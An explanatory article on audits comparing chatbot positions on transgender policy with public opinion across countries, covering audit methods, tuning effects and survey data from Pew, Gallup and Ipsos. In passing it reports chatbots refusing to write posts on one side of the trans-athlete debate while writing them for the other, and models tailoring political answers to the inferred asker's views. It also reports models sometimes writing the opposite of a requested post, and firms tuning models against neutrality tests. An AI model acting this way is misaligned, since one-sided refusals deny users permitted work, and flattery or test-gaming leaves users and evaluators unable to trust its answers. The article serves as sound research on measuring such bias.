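# Audits of chatbot positions on gender identity compared with public opinion across countries

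## What these audits measure

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups put political questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and compare the answers with public opinion. An audit is a test of this kind with fixed questions and a scheme for classifying the answers. Many audits include questions about transgender people, whose sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither differs from the sex recorded at birth. Auditors have often concluded that the major chatbots are more progressive than the public on such questions. Whether they are right depends on the question, the chatbot, the public used for comparison and the decisions the auditors make.

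### One question and three kinds of answer

In 2025, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked about requiring trans athletes to compete on teams that match their sex at birth. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, used nearly the same wording to find out which side their American participants were on before showing them chatbot answers on the issue.

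A chatbot might argue only one side. It might say that male puberty leaves lasting advantages in strength and speed, so fair competition for women requires teams based on sex at birth. Or it might say that trans athletes are few, that hormone treatment narrows any advantage, and that a blanket rule excludes people from school sport for little gain. It might instead give both sides, with one paragraph on fairness and safety, another of the same length on inclusion, and a closing sentence that leaves the choice to the reader. It might also refuse, saying that it does not take positions on political questions.

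Stray and colleagues allow that refusal can be neutral, but it is neutral only if the chatbot refuses both sides alike. In 2024 Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, asked chatbots for Facebook posts supporting and countering a series of controversial statements. Every chatbot refused to write posts opposing trans women's participation in women's tournaments, while most of them wrote posts supporting it, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024). An auditor who treated the refusals as missing data would have missed the main finding. Refusals have since become rarer, as The Future of Free Speech reported in *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025).

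### Terms, and four kinds of question

Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both or neither. A trans person may act on it in several ways. Social transition means living in that gender in daily life, usually with a new name, new pronouns and different clothes. Medical transition means taking hormones, having surgery or, for some adolescents, taking drugs that suspend puberty. Legal gender recognition is the procedure by which a state changes the sex or gender on documents such as a birth certificate or passport. Some states accept a declaration, others require a medical diagnosis or surgery, and others have no procedure.

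A voter may well support one of these steps and oppose another, but audit items do not always separate them. The New York Sun article *Researchers Say AI Chatbots by Google, OpenAI, Others Overwhelmingly Favor Left-Wing Political Perspectives* described an audit in which almost all models supported a statement on the legal recognition of transgender rights "including access to medical transition". Support for that statement could mean support for new passports, for access to hormones, or for both.

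The vocabulary is disputed. Pew's question refers to the sex that athletes "were assigned at birth", a phrase critics reject because, they say, doctors observe a baby's sex and do not assign it. Many trans people object to "biological male" as a description of a trans woman. "Gender-affirming care" implies approval. "Sex recorded at birth" and "medical transition" are plainer, though no wording satisfies everyone. A poll or prompt that uses one side's terms may shift the answers. As labels for positions, "progressive" means favouring recognition or accommodation of gender identity, and "restrictive" means favouring rules based on sex recorded at birth. Both labels apply to one policy question at a time, since the same person may support easy changes of documents and strict rules in sport.

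Audits also mix questions of different kinds, and a difference between chatbot and public has a different meaning for each.

| Kind | Example | What a difference from the public could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Can a person's gender differ from their sex? | Different meanings of the word "gender" |
| Fact | How far does hormone treatment reduce athletic advantage? | Better or worse information |
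| Policy | Should adults be able to change the sex on their documents by declaration? | Different values, or different beliefs about the consequences |
| Courtesy | How do I use they/them pronouns? | A norm of politeness that part of the public does not share |

Comparing chatbot answers with an opinion poll makes most sense for policy questions. Stray and colleagues chose value-driven policy questions for this reason, though they also argue that most real controversies mix facts with values. People also disagree about which questions are factual. In Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you*, Michael Ann DeVito, a communication scholar who studied chatbot answers to questions about trans people, objects to both-sides answers on gender-affirming procedures because "the science is actually really settled". But health authorities in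 England and Sweden have restricted puberty-suppressing drugs for minors because they judged the evidence weak. A both-sides answer on medical transition will therefore count as an error if the auditor classes the question as factual, but may count as a success if the auditor classes it as policy.

### How a chatbot comes to have a default answer

A chatbot's default answer is what it says when the prompt contains nothing about the user and assigns it no political role. This answer originates in a large collection of books, websites and forum posts, from which a language model learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The result is a base model, which continues a text the way such texts usually continue. Given a question about trans athletes, it might continue with a newspaper column, a forum argument or more questions of the same kind. People who write a lot online are overrepresented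 in the training text, which contains far more English than most other languages.

Developers then tune the base model to follow instructions and to suit human raters. Usually, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a separate program, the reward model, to predict their picks, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with that program. If raters prefer progressive answers, or merely answers that sound kind and inclusive, the tuned model will produce more of them.

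There is some evidence that tuning moves models to the left. Fulay and his colleagues, whose work Communications of the ACM described in 2024, found that reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and suspected that the human ratings were the cause. But the lean remained when they trained reward models on factual and scientific material with the explicit political content removed, which suggests that the raters' opinions are not the whole explanation. Faulborn, Sen, Pellert and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared tuned and untuned models across 88,110 responses and found the tuned ones generally further left, although the measurements often changed with the prompt. Both results concern general political lean, which may not carry over to every question about trans people. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in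 AI Systems* (2025) also reports that fairly cheap extra training on politically skewed data can move a model to the left, the centre or the right.

Written instructions can also affect a chatbot's answers. Companies set usage policies, draft guidelines for tuning, and often place a hidden text, the system prompt, before each conversation. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that American raters saw less bias in models' answers when Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told the models to adopt a neutral stance. Rules on hate speech are particularly relevant to questions about transgender people. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of eight companies and found that only Mistral AI precisely defined which groups its hate-speech rules protect. A chatbot tuned to a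 vague rule could easily treat an argument for restricting transgender people's participation in sport as an attack on them.

Default answers can change from one version of a model to the next, so each audit result applies to one version at one date. Meta reported that its Llama 4 model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. Since July 2025 the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Stray and colleagues note that companies have tuned their models against neutrality tests in response. Even a single version can take different positions when given the same prompt, because chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the auditors in The New York Sun's article ran each prompt 100 times per model.

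### The four steps of an audit

In every full comparison with public opinion, auditors choose questions, get answers from the chatbot, classify those answers, and compare them with survey answers from a chosen population, called the benchmark public. Errors can occur at each step.

Many auditors take their questions from an existing questionnaire. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a Danish audit that took statements from tests matching voters with candidates and used them to place the models on two scales, economic and libertarian–authoritarian. A total score on such a scale can hide the answer to any single item, and a questionnaire may have only one item on trans people or none. Other auditors collect questions that people have asked online. DeVito's team took 825 from the question-and-answer site Quora.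 Stray and colleagues took theirs from Reddit, where one user taunted people who had wanted to ban trans women from the Olympics by asking where all the gold medals were. Such questions are closer to what people ask chatbots, but no pollster has put them to a national sample.

Some auditors let the chatbot write freely. Others use forced choice, where the prompt makes the model pick one of the listed options and forbids explanation or refusal. Forced choice gives clean data, but the chatbot might never volunteer the recorded position to a user. Cues about the person asking also affect the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found that six models leaned left on American political questions by default and moved sharply right when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. They argue that even a bare survey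 question carries a cue, because models asked to describe the likely asker nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

Auditors have to interpret free-text answers, unlike ticked options, and readers disagree about them. In DeVito's team, members who were not trans sometimes missed hostility that trans members noticed. Auditors also need a rule for what counts as a refusal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, and as compliance if it did what the user wanted and added counterarguments. The distinction matters in practice. Researchers at Princeton found that some models, when asked for a post against a given view, wrote one in favour of it 22% of the time.

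Both-sides answers cause the most trouble. Suppose a chatbot is asked about trans athletes 100 times and gives 20 progressive answers, 5 restrictive ones and 75 that set out both sides, while 35% of the benchmark public takes the progressive position. An auditor who drops the both-sides answers counts 20 progressive answers out of 25, or 80%, and reports that the chatbot is 45 points more progressive than the public. An auditor who keeps them in the total reports 20%, which makes the chatbot 15 points less progressive than the public. But counting every both-sides answer as neutral would be too simple. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, raises the case of a model that always mentions both sides' arguments but always picks the left-wing policy when it has to choose.

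The gap is the difference between a chatbot's answers and those of the benchmark public on a given question, so it depends on which public the auditor chooses. An answer that is ordinary in one country may be far from the majority view in another, and an old poll may no longer reflect a country's opinion. Some auditors instead measure distance from the midpoint of a questionnaire, which may not match average opinion in any country. Others, including Törnberg and Schimmel, compare models with supporters of two American parties. A model can be closer to Democrats than to Republicans and still be near the average American, and the comparison doesn't measure how close it is to opinion in Poland or India.

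### The claim under test

The claim is that the major chatbots are more progressive on transgender issues than the public in most countries, not just the United States. It covers the default answers that several companies' models give to several policy questions.

The best evidence that chatbots are more progressive on gender identity than most publics would come from asking current chatbots and representative samples in many countries the same questions, in the same wording. The questions would cover official documents, sport and medical treatment separately, and would distinguish treatment of minors from treatment of adults. Auditors would ask each chatbot many times, in the languages of the survey, in both forced-choice and free-text formats, and would publish refusals and both-sides answers along with the rest. The claim would hold if most of the chatbots chose the progressive option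 more often than most of the publics did, under any reasonable way of counting the answers.

The claim would fail if the chatbots' answers fell within the ordinary range of national opinion, or if the gap appeared only under forced choice or only against the more restrictive countries. A single dissenting chatbot would narrow the claim but not refute it. Grok may be one, since in the study by Stray and colleagues its default answers on trans athletes got more approval from people who favour teams based on sex at birth than from people who oppose them. However, approval measures how readers receive an answer, and a reader with restrictive views may approve of an answer that takes no position.

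Much of the evidence is less direct. A left-leaning score on a general political test supports the claim only if the lean extends to transgender questions. A survey question on homosexuality can substitute where pollsters didn't ask about trans people, but opinion on the two subjects may differ within the same country. Even a careful American comparison covers only one public. The claim may also hold for only some questions, for instance if chatbots are much more supportive of legal recognition than most publics but present both sides on trans athletes in sport.

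## What people in different countries think about transgender issues

In all 26 countries covered by Ipsos' *LGBT+ Pride Report 2026* (2026), more than half of respondents wanted transgender people protected from discrimination in jobs and housing. In 24 of them, more people opposed than supported letting trans athletes compete according to their gender identity. On toilets, official documents and medical care for teenagers, the progressive side was larger in most countries, but not in the United States or Great Britain. A chatbot that took the progressive side of every question would therefore agree with most respondents in every country about discrimination, disagree with the larger side in nearly every country about sport, and match opinion in some countries better than others on the rest.

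### The main surveys

Pew Research Center asked Americans about the same set of transgender policies in May 2022 and February 2025. The first survey reached 10,188 adults, according to Georgia Voice's *Mixed views among U.S. adults on trans issues*, and the second reached 5,097. Pew recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random and weights the answers to represent the adult population. Beshay (2025) describes what changed between the two surveys in *Americans have grown more supportive of restrictions for trans people*. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with transgender athletes on sports teams* (2026) draws partly on a newer survey of 10,357 adults from November 2025. That survey covered comfort with trans athletes and views on what makes someone a man or a woman, but none of the policies.

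Three other American pollsters have published more recent or differently worded results. Gallup telephones about 1,000 adults every May, and Gallup (2026) has the latest round. PRRI, an institute that studies religion and politics, interviewed more than 22,000 adults during 2025 for *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most say gender is determined at birth* (2025) is based on a poll of 1,175 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

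The most useful source for comparing countries is Ipsos, a polling company that asks online samples the same questions each spring. Its 2026 survey had 19,019 respondents, with about 1,000 in each of the larger countries and 500 in each of the others. In the 2026 report, the columns showing agreement on toilets and on official documents repeat the previous year's figures for each country, apparently because of a printing error, so Ipsos' *LGBT+ Pride Report 2025* (2025) is the safer source for those two questions.

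The table gives the share on the progressive side first and the restrictive side second. The other respondents took neither side or gave no answer. Gallup's *Two-Thirds in U.S. Prefer Birth Sex on IDs, in Athletics* is the source of one of the American figures on sport.

| Issue | Survey | Date | Progressive / restrictive, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from discrimination | Pew Research Center | Feb 2025 | US 56 / 16 |
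| | Ipsos | Apr–May 2026 | Thailand 87 / 7; Great Britain 74 / 15; US 71 / 21; Poland 58 / 25; Türkiye 51 / 36 |
| A third option on passports and other documents | Ipsos | Apr–May 2025 | Thailand 73 / 18; Spain 54 / 31; Australia 44 / 42; US 38 / 48; Great Britain 35 / 52; Poland 33 / 45 |
| Toilets and other single-sex facilities | Beshay (Pew data) | Feb 2025 | US 26 / 49 |
| | PRRI | 2025 | US 40 / 56 |
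| | Ipsos | Apr–May 2025 | Thailand 79 / 15; Germany 57 / 29; Canada 47 / 40; US 38 / 47; Great Britain 30 / 54 |
| Sport | Pew Research Center | Feb 2025 | US 15 / 66 |
| | Gallup | May 2025 | US 24 / 69 |
| | Ipsos | Apr–May 2026 | Thailand 44 / 26; South Africa 38 / 38; Germany 22 / 41; US 21 / 55; Great Britain 15 / 62; South Korea 13 / 53 |
| Medical care for teenagers | Ipsos | Apr–May 2026 | Thailand 79 / 12; Japan 57 / 21; Australia 48 / 39; US 40 / 48; Great Britain 37 / 46; Hungary 35 / 49 |
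| Whether gender can differ from sex at birth | Pew Research Center | Nov 2025 | US 31 / 67 |

### Discrimination and official documents

Protection from discrimination is the most widely accepted of these policies. Even in Türkiye, the least supportive country in the Ipsos survey, supporters of protection outnumbered opponents by 15 points. Support has fallen in the United States, but opposition remains uncommon. The Washington Times (2022) reported an earlier Pew finding that 64% favoured policies protecting trans people in jobs, housing and public spaces. By February 2025, Pew's figure was 56%, with 16% opposed. PRRI asked about protections for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people together and found a similar fall, from 80% in 2022 to 72% in 2025.

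Legal recognition is harder to compare, because the polls used different questions. In May 2025 Gallup asked for the first time whether passports and driving licences should show birth sex or gender identity, and 66% of Americans chose birth sex. About nine in ten Republicans chose birth sex, while 54% of Democrats chose gender identity. In an earlier survey, described in Axios' *Survey* (2025), PRRI asked about laws that would require a person's driving licence or ID to match their sex at birth. Among Democrats, 60% opposed such laws, compared with 14% of Republicans.

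Ipsos asks whether documents should offer an option other than "male" and "female" for people who identify as neither. More people agreed than disagreed in 17 of the 26 countries. These figures are only a rough guide to opinion on changing a person's recorded sex, because a respondent could accept that a trans woman's passport should say "female" and still see no need for a third category, or the reverse. Two European surveys have included closer questions. The European Union's Eurobarometer survey on discrimination has covered whether transgender people should be able to change their civil documents to match their gender identity, and the British Social Attitudes survey has covered the same issue for birth certificates.

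### Toilets

Americans lean towards restricting which toilets trans people can use, though the margin varies by pollster. According to Beshay, 49% favoured laws requiring trans people to use public toilets that match their sex at birth, up 8 points since 2022, and 26% opposed them. PRRI put support for such laws at 56%. AP-NORC found that 55% opposed letting transgender students use school toilets that match their gender identity.

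Ipsos asked whether trans people should be allowed into the public restrooms and other single-sex facilities that match their gender identity. More people agreed than disagreed in 17 of the 26 countries, including Germany, Spain, France, Sweden and Canada. Support was lowest in Great Britain, at 30%, down 10 points in two years. The wording does not cover every single-sex space that people argue about, however. Prisons, women's refuges and hospital wards raise problems of their own, and someone who answers with a café toilet in mind may think differently about a refuge.

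### Sport

Pollsters have asked Americans about trans athletes in several ways, and each time only a minority took the progressive position. In February 2025, Pew found that 66% favoured laws requiring that "transgender athletes compete on teams that match the sex they were assigned at birth", 15% opposed them and 19% chose neither. In Gallup's poll that May, 24% said trans athletes should be able to play on teams that match their gender identity, down from 34% in 2021. Suncoast Searchlight (2025) reported that 25% agreed with a narrower statement in an NBC News poll, that trans women athletes should be permitted to compete in female sports. The American figure in the 2026 Ipsos survey was 21%.

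Since 2022, support for the requirement that Pew described has risen from 85% to 88% among Republicans and from 37% to 45% among Democrats. The November 2025 survey found that 73% of Americans, and 55% of Democrats, were uncomfortable with trans athletes competing on teams that don't match their sex at birth.

Thailand was the only country in the 2026 Ipsos survey where supporters of trans athletes competing by gender identity outnumbered opponents. South Africans were evenly split. Average support across the 23 countries included in every survey fell from 32% in 2021 to 22% in 2025, and stayed there in 2026. Support fell much more in some countries, from 50% to 31% in Spain and from 48% to 23% in Argentina. An auditor who compared a current chatbot with Spain's 2021 figure would understate the gap between the chatbot and public opinion by 19 points.

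None of these questions distinguishes between primary-school football and the Olympic Games, or between trans athletes who went through male puberty and those who did not. All were asked before June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states can restrict trans women and girls from playing women's and girls' sport.

### Medical treatment of minors

Polls differ widely on how many Americans support banning gender-transition care for minors. In Pew's February 2025 survey, 56% favoured banning health professionals from providing this care, up from 46% in 2022. In May 2025, AP-NORC found that 46% favoured banning treatment for people under 19. A year earlier, just over a third of Americans favoured a ban and just over 60% opposed one, according to Gallup's *Slim Majority of U.S. Adults Still Say Changing Gender Is Morally Wrong*.

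Gallup tested its own wording by asking half the sample a general question about "treatments and medical procedures" and the other half one that named psychological support, hormonal treatments and surgery. The results were statistically similar. Gallup suggested that Americans dislike bans in general, pointing to its polls on cigarettes and handguns. That can't explain the difference from Pew, which also asked about a ban and found majority support. The polls were also taken at different times, but Pew measured a rise of only ten points over nearly three years, and the two polls are about twenty points apart. Other possible reasons are that Gallup described the treatment as help for minors and that its respondents answered aloud to an interviewer.

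"Treatment" also covers several kinds of care. Ipsos asked whether transgender teenagers should have access to "gender-affirming care" if their parents consent, and gave counselling and hormone replacement treatment as examples. People who support counselling but oppose hormones have no good way to answer. The positive wording of "gender-affirming care" and the condition of parental consent may both make people more likely to agree.

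With that wording, the progressive side was larger in all of the 26 countries except the United States, Sweden, Great Britain and Hungary. In Sweden, agreement fell from 51% in 2023 to 39% in 2026. A poll can't show whether the official restrictions on puberty-suppressing drugs there changed public opinion or whether the same doubts about the evidence led to both.

Many people who would allow treatment for gender transition evidently don't want to share its cost. Ipsos also asked whether health insurance should cover gender transition no differently from other medical procedures, without limiting the question to minors. More people agreed than disagreed in only nine countries. In Great Britain, 27% agreed and 54% disagreed.

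### Whether gender can differ from sex at birth

Pew asks respondents which statement comes closer to their view: whether someone is a man or a woman is determined by their sex at birth, or someone can be a man or a woman even if that differs from their sex at birth. In November 2025, 67% chose the first and 31% the second. The share choosing the first was 54% in 2017, 56% in 2021 and 60% in 2022. In May 2025, AP-NORC found that 68% held the first view. About half of Democrats in that poll thought that someone's identity can differ from their sex at birth, compared with 22% of independents and 11% of Republicans.

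People's answers about whether gender can differ from sex at birth don't determine their views on policy. Among the Americans who told Pew that it can, 37% were uncomfortable with trans athletes on teams that don't match their birth sex. Some respondents may also be answering based on how they define words. A person who uses "woman" to mean an adult female will say that sex at birth determines gender, whatever they think about passport rules.

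Gallup asks Americans whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable. In May 2026, 38% said it was and 57% said it was morally wrong, compared with 46% and 51% in 2021. In 2025, Gallup also asked what makes people transgender, and 50% attributed it to influences such as upbringing and environment, while 30% attributed it to biology. The 2026 Ipsos survey did not cover morality or causes, so a chatbot's statement that gender and sex can differ has a clear benchmark in American opinion but none across these 26 countries.

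### Support for protection alongside restrictions

Many people in the United States and Great Britain support both protecting trans people from discrimination and basing sports teams on sex at birth. In Pew's February 2025 survey, 56% of Americans backed the protection and 66% backed the sport requirement. Those shares add up to 122%, so at least 22% of Americans must hold both views. In Great Britain, where the Ipsos figures are 74% and 62%, the overlap is at least 36%. The real overlaps are probably larger.

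PRRI found that 71% of Americans agreed that "transgender people deserve the same rights and protections as other Americans". Of those who agreed, 49% also favoured laws requiring trans people to use toilets that match their sex at birth, so about a third of all American adults held both views.

A person can consistently think that an employer should not sack a woman for being trans and that she should not race against women who did not go through male puberty. Others may well think the toilet laws deny the equal rights that the first statement describes. Either way, a single figure for how progressive the public is on trans issues cannot predict how people will answer a particular question, and an average over several questions would hide the disagreement about sport.

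Opinion can differ as much within a country as between countries. In the 2026 Gallup poll, 57% of Americans aged 18 to 34 found changing one's gender morally acceptable, against 24% of those aged 55 and over. The figure was 60% for Democrats and 5% for Republicans. Across the countries in the 2025 Ipsos survey, 35% of women born since 1996 supported trans athletes competing by gender identity, compared with 20% of men the same age. Even LGBTQ Americans are divided on sport. In a Pew survey, 45% said they would be very or extremely comfortable with trans athletes on teams that don't match their birth sex, and 34% said they would be uncomfortable.

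### Why homosexuality is a poor substitute

The World Values Survey is attractive for comparing chatbots with world opinion because it covers many countries that Ipsos leaves out, but its core questionnaire for the 2017–2022 round did not ask about transgender people. It asked whether homosexuality can be justified, on a scale from one to ten, and whether respondents would object to homosexual neighbours. These questions are only proxies for opinion on gender identity.

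Gallup asks about gay or lesbian relations and changing one's gender in the same list and with the same wording, so the results can be compared directly. In May 2026, 62% of Americans called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, and 38% said the same of changing one's gender. Using the first figure in place of the second would make the American public look much more progressive on changing one's gender than it is. Views on gay and lesbian relations are a better proxy for change over time, since between 2021 and 2026 acceptance fell by 7 points on gay and lesbian relations and by 8 points on changing one's gender.

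Across countries the error can go in either direction. The 2026 Ipsos survey asked about same-sex marriage as well as care for transgender teenagers:

- In Sweden 73% supported same-sex marriage, and 39% agreed that teenagers should have access to care.
- In Great Britain the figures were 66% and 37%.
- In Japan they were 34% and 57%.
- In Singapore they were 26% and 59%.

Of these four countries, the two with the most support for same-sex marriage have the least support for gender-affirming care for teenagers. The levels of support aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ in form and Ipsos offered a middle option of legal recognition without marriage, but these differences don't explain the reversed order as easily. World Values Survey data can show how a chatbot compares with the public in many countries on homosexuality, but they allow at best a guess about trans policy.

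### Wording and undecided respondents

Polls disagree partly because they offer different answer options. In its February 2025 survey, Pew let people say that they neither favoured nor opposed a policy, and many did. Ipsos offered only degrees of agreement and disagreement, with no middle option, for its items on protection, toilets, documents and teenagers' care. This is probably why 71% of Americans supported protection in the Ipsos survey and 56% in Pew's. Among those who took a side, support was nearly the same, at 77% in the Ipsos survey and 78% in Pew's.

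The same calculation doesn't reconcile the polls on toilets. Of the Americans who took a side, 35% were on the progressive side in Pew's survey, 42% in PRRI's and 45% in the 2025 Ipsos survey. Pew and PRRI asked about laws that require people to use the toilet of their birth sex. Ipsos asked whether trans people should be "allowed" to use the other one. Some respondents agree with whatever statement they hear, and Ipsos worded its statements on toilets, documents and care so that agreement was the progressive answer. This may have somewhat inflated the progressive leads on those items. But the format alone doesn't explain them, because the insurance question had the same format and more people disagreed than agreed in most countries.

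Ipsos used a different format for sport, asking whether people supported the policy, opposed it or did neither. That format can change the result considerably, as other questions in the 2026 survey show. In Hungary, 68% agreed that lesbian, gay and bisexual people should be protected from discrimination, and 63% agreed for transgender people. But only 33% supported "laws banning discrimination against LGBT people", and 30% opposed them. South Korea had a similar drop, from about 60% on the first two questions to 31% on the third. The mention of laws may have put some people off, and the middle option let people who were unsure avoid choosing a side.

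Often, a large share of people take neither side. On sport it was 37% in Germany and 41% in Japan. On whether transgender people should serve in the military, AP-NORC found 37% of Americans in favour, 26% opposed and 36% neutral. Some of these people have no opinion, while others may have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or may not want to tell a pollster what they think. An auditor who reports only the progressive share groups them all with the opponents, while leaving them out makes the public look more decided than it is. This choice matters when comparing the public with a chatbot that often declines to pick a side.

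### Who answers the polls

Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 16 of the 26 countries. In the other ten (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ireland, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye), respondents are more urban, more educated or richer than the general population. These ten include the two countries where trans athletes had the most support, Thailand and South Africa. Opinion in rural Thailand may be quite different from the Thai figures in the table.

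The contrast between opinion on trans athletes and opinion on care for teenagers doesn't come from the ten countries with unrepresentative samples. In each of the other 16, more people opposed than supported trans athletes competing by gender identity. On care for teenagers, the progressive side was still larger in 12 of the 16.

Small changes in the survey results are less reliable than large ones. Ipsos puts the margin of error at about 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500. Support for trans athletes in Thailand fell from 50% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, which could be due to chance. The ten-point fall in the average since 2021 is almost certainly too large to explain that way.

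Campaign groups also commission polls, and they choose which results to publicise. ILGA-Europe, a federation of LGBTI rights groups, collects survey findings from across the continent. Its *Annual Review 2026 Public Opinion* (2026) includes a study by the Swiss institute gfs-Zürich in which 83% of 1,010 adults expressed support for LGBTI rights. The institute may have done its work well, but a question about rights in general reveals little about views on sport or puberty blockers, as the American and British results show. A group on the other side can get an equally lopsided figure by asking only about sport. The full list of questions in any commissioned poll is worth checking, including those the sponsor left out of its press release.

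The largest limitation is the choice of countries. The Ipsos surveys do not include China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Russia or any Arab country, and South Africa is the only African country among the 26. The averages also give each country equal weight, so Ireland counts as much as Brazil. The evidence for a claim that chatbots are more progressive than the public "in most countries" is therefore good for Europe, North America and a few other places, but very limited for most of Asia and Africa.

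## Political-orientation tests and voting questionnaires

The Political Compass, an online quiz that researchers have often used to place chatbots on a political scale, has no question about transgender people. Much of the belief that chatbots lean left still comes from results on this quiz and similar questionnaires.

### How answers become a score

A political-orientation test turns agreement with many statements into a position on one or more scales. The historian and journalist Wayne Brittenden designed the Political Compass, which went online in 2001, according to Columbia Political Review's *The Political Compass Test and the Death of Politics*. Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for each of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". There is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position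 on an economic scale, from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and on a social scale, from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

In a voting-advice questionnaire, parties or candidates answer a set of policy questions, voters answer the same ones, and the software ranks the parties or candidates by how closely their answers match the voter's. For Smartvote, the Swiss version, political scientists draft a short questionnaire of 30 questions and a long one of 75. About 85% of parliamentary candidates have a profile on Smartvote, and one voter in five consults Smartvote, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024). Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has three answer options and Smartvote has at least four, and users of both can give a question double weight or none, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025). iSideWith, which has American and British editions,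 shows how far a respondent agrees with each party.

The arithmetic can be quite simple. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, used Smartvote to compare language models with members of the Swiss parliament. A "yes" counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and "no" as 0. The score for a model and a party is

Agreement = 100 × (1 − mean squared difference / 100²)

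where the mean covers all the shared questions and all the party's members. If a model answers "yes" and a member "rather yes", the difference is 25 and their agreement on that question is 93.75. If the member answers "no", it is zero.

### Counting the questions on transgender people

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reprints all 62 statements of the Political Compass. Two concern homosexuality: one is about adoption by same-sex couples, and the other denies that anyone can feel naturally homosexual. Another describes homemaking as a mother's first duty. None concerns transgender people or gender identity, so a Political Compass score provides no direct evidence of a chatbot's views on them. It supports at most a guess, which assumes that liberal answers about abortion or marijuana accompany progressive answers about transgender policy. Among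 people, that assumption is weak for transgender people's participation in sport, on which even US Democrats are divided.

The other three questionnaires have no permanent list of questions to count. Smartvote has used about 200 questions over the last three national elections. The Wahl-O-Mat editions for two German states in 2024 covered local matters such as the closure of a regional airport. iSideWith's American and British editions also differ. An edition might contain no questions on transgender policy, or one, or several. Auditors who use these questionnaires mostly report positions on a scale or levels of agreement with parties, not answers to single questions.

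Even where an edition has one such question, it barely affects the total score. Barmettler used 67 of Smartvote's 75 questions, leaving out eight on budgets. If a model went from complete agreement with a party to complete disagreement on one of the 67, its agreement score with that party would fall by 1.5 points out of 100. A chatbot could therefore take the most restrictive position on legal gender recognition and still come out closest to the left.

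Scores by subject are somewhat more informative, but they also combine several questions. On Smartvote, the models were significantly to the left in nine of 13 policy categories. The four exceptions included ethics, where a question on gender identity might well belong.

At least one newer test covers the subject. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, replaced questionnaires with 20 role-play scenarios, including one titled "Gender & Sports: The Fairness Act". The model plays the parent of a team captain who thinks the situation is unfair but is afraid to speak up. It has to choose which is non-negotiable, her chance to compete or her social and moral standing. Three language models scored the answers from −100 for conservative values to 100 for liberal ones. Across all scenarios, seven of the eight models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8 and varied widely. However,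 the same judges gave 15.5 to a control answer that Khetan and Khetan wrote to be balanced, so part of the measured lean probably comes from the judges. The averages also combine the sports scenario with others on subjects such as labour unions and free healthcare.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, was among the first to give political-orientation tests to ChatGPT. His February 2023 study placed it at about −5 on both scales of the Political Compass. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.7 on the economic scale and −4.2 on the social one. On iSideWith, they agreed more with the Democrats and the Greens than with the Republicans and the Libertarians. On its British edition, they agreed more with Labour, the Liberal Democrats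 and Sinn Féin than with the Conservatives and the Democratic Unionists.

Another of the 11 tests, the Political Spectrum Quiz, has a separate scale for "culture war" issues. The models averaged −3.2 on this scale, where negative scores are culturally liberal. This may be the closest Rozado's results come to measuring views on gender identity. The Nolan Test, however, classified most of the same models as centrist.

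Rozado's prompts told the models to choose one of the listed answers, and the software repeated a question up to ten times if a model didn't comply. GPT-4 gave no usable answer in 33% of its responses, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences. Such responses affected the scores only if all ten attempts failed, but someone who asked GPT-4 the same questions in conversation would often have received them.

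In his 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado acknowledged that most conversations with chatbots involve no fixed list of answers. He combined three orientation tests with three measures based on free text from 20 chat models. The first free-text measure compared the models' vocabulary with two-word terms that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use disproportionately, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget". For the second, GPT-4o mini classified the models' policy recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and for the third, it rated how positively they wrote about 290 public figures.

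All 20 models leaned left on the combined score. A small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2b, and an early version of Grok leaned least, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash leaned most. Rozado cautions that a different mix of methods might change the ranking. But the free-text measures pointed the same way as the tests, which makes the general lean hard to dismiss as a product of forced-choice questions. The free-text measures are no more specific about gender identity than the tests are.

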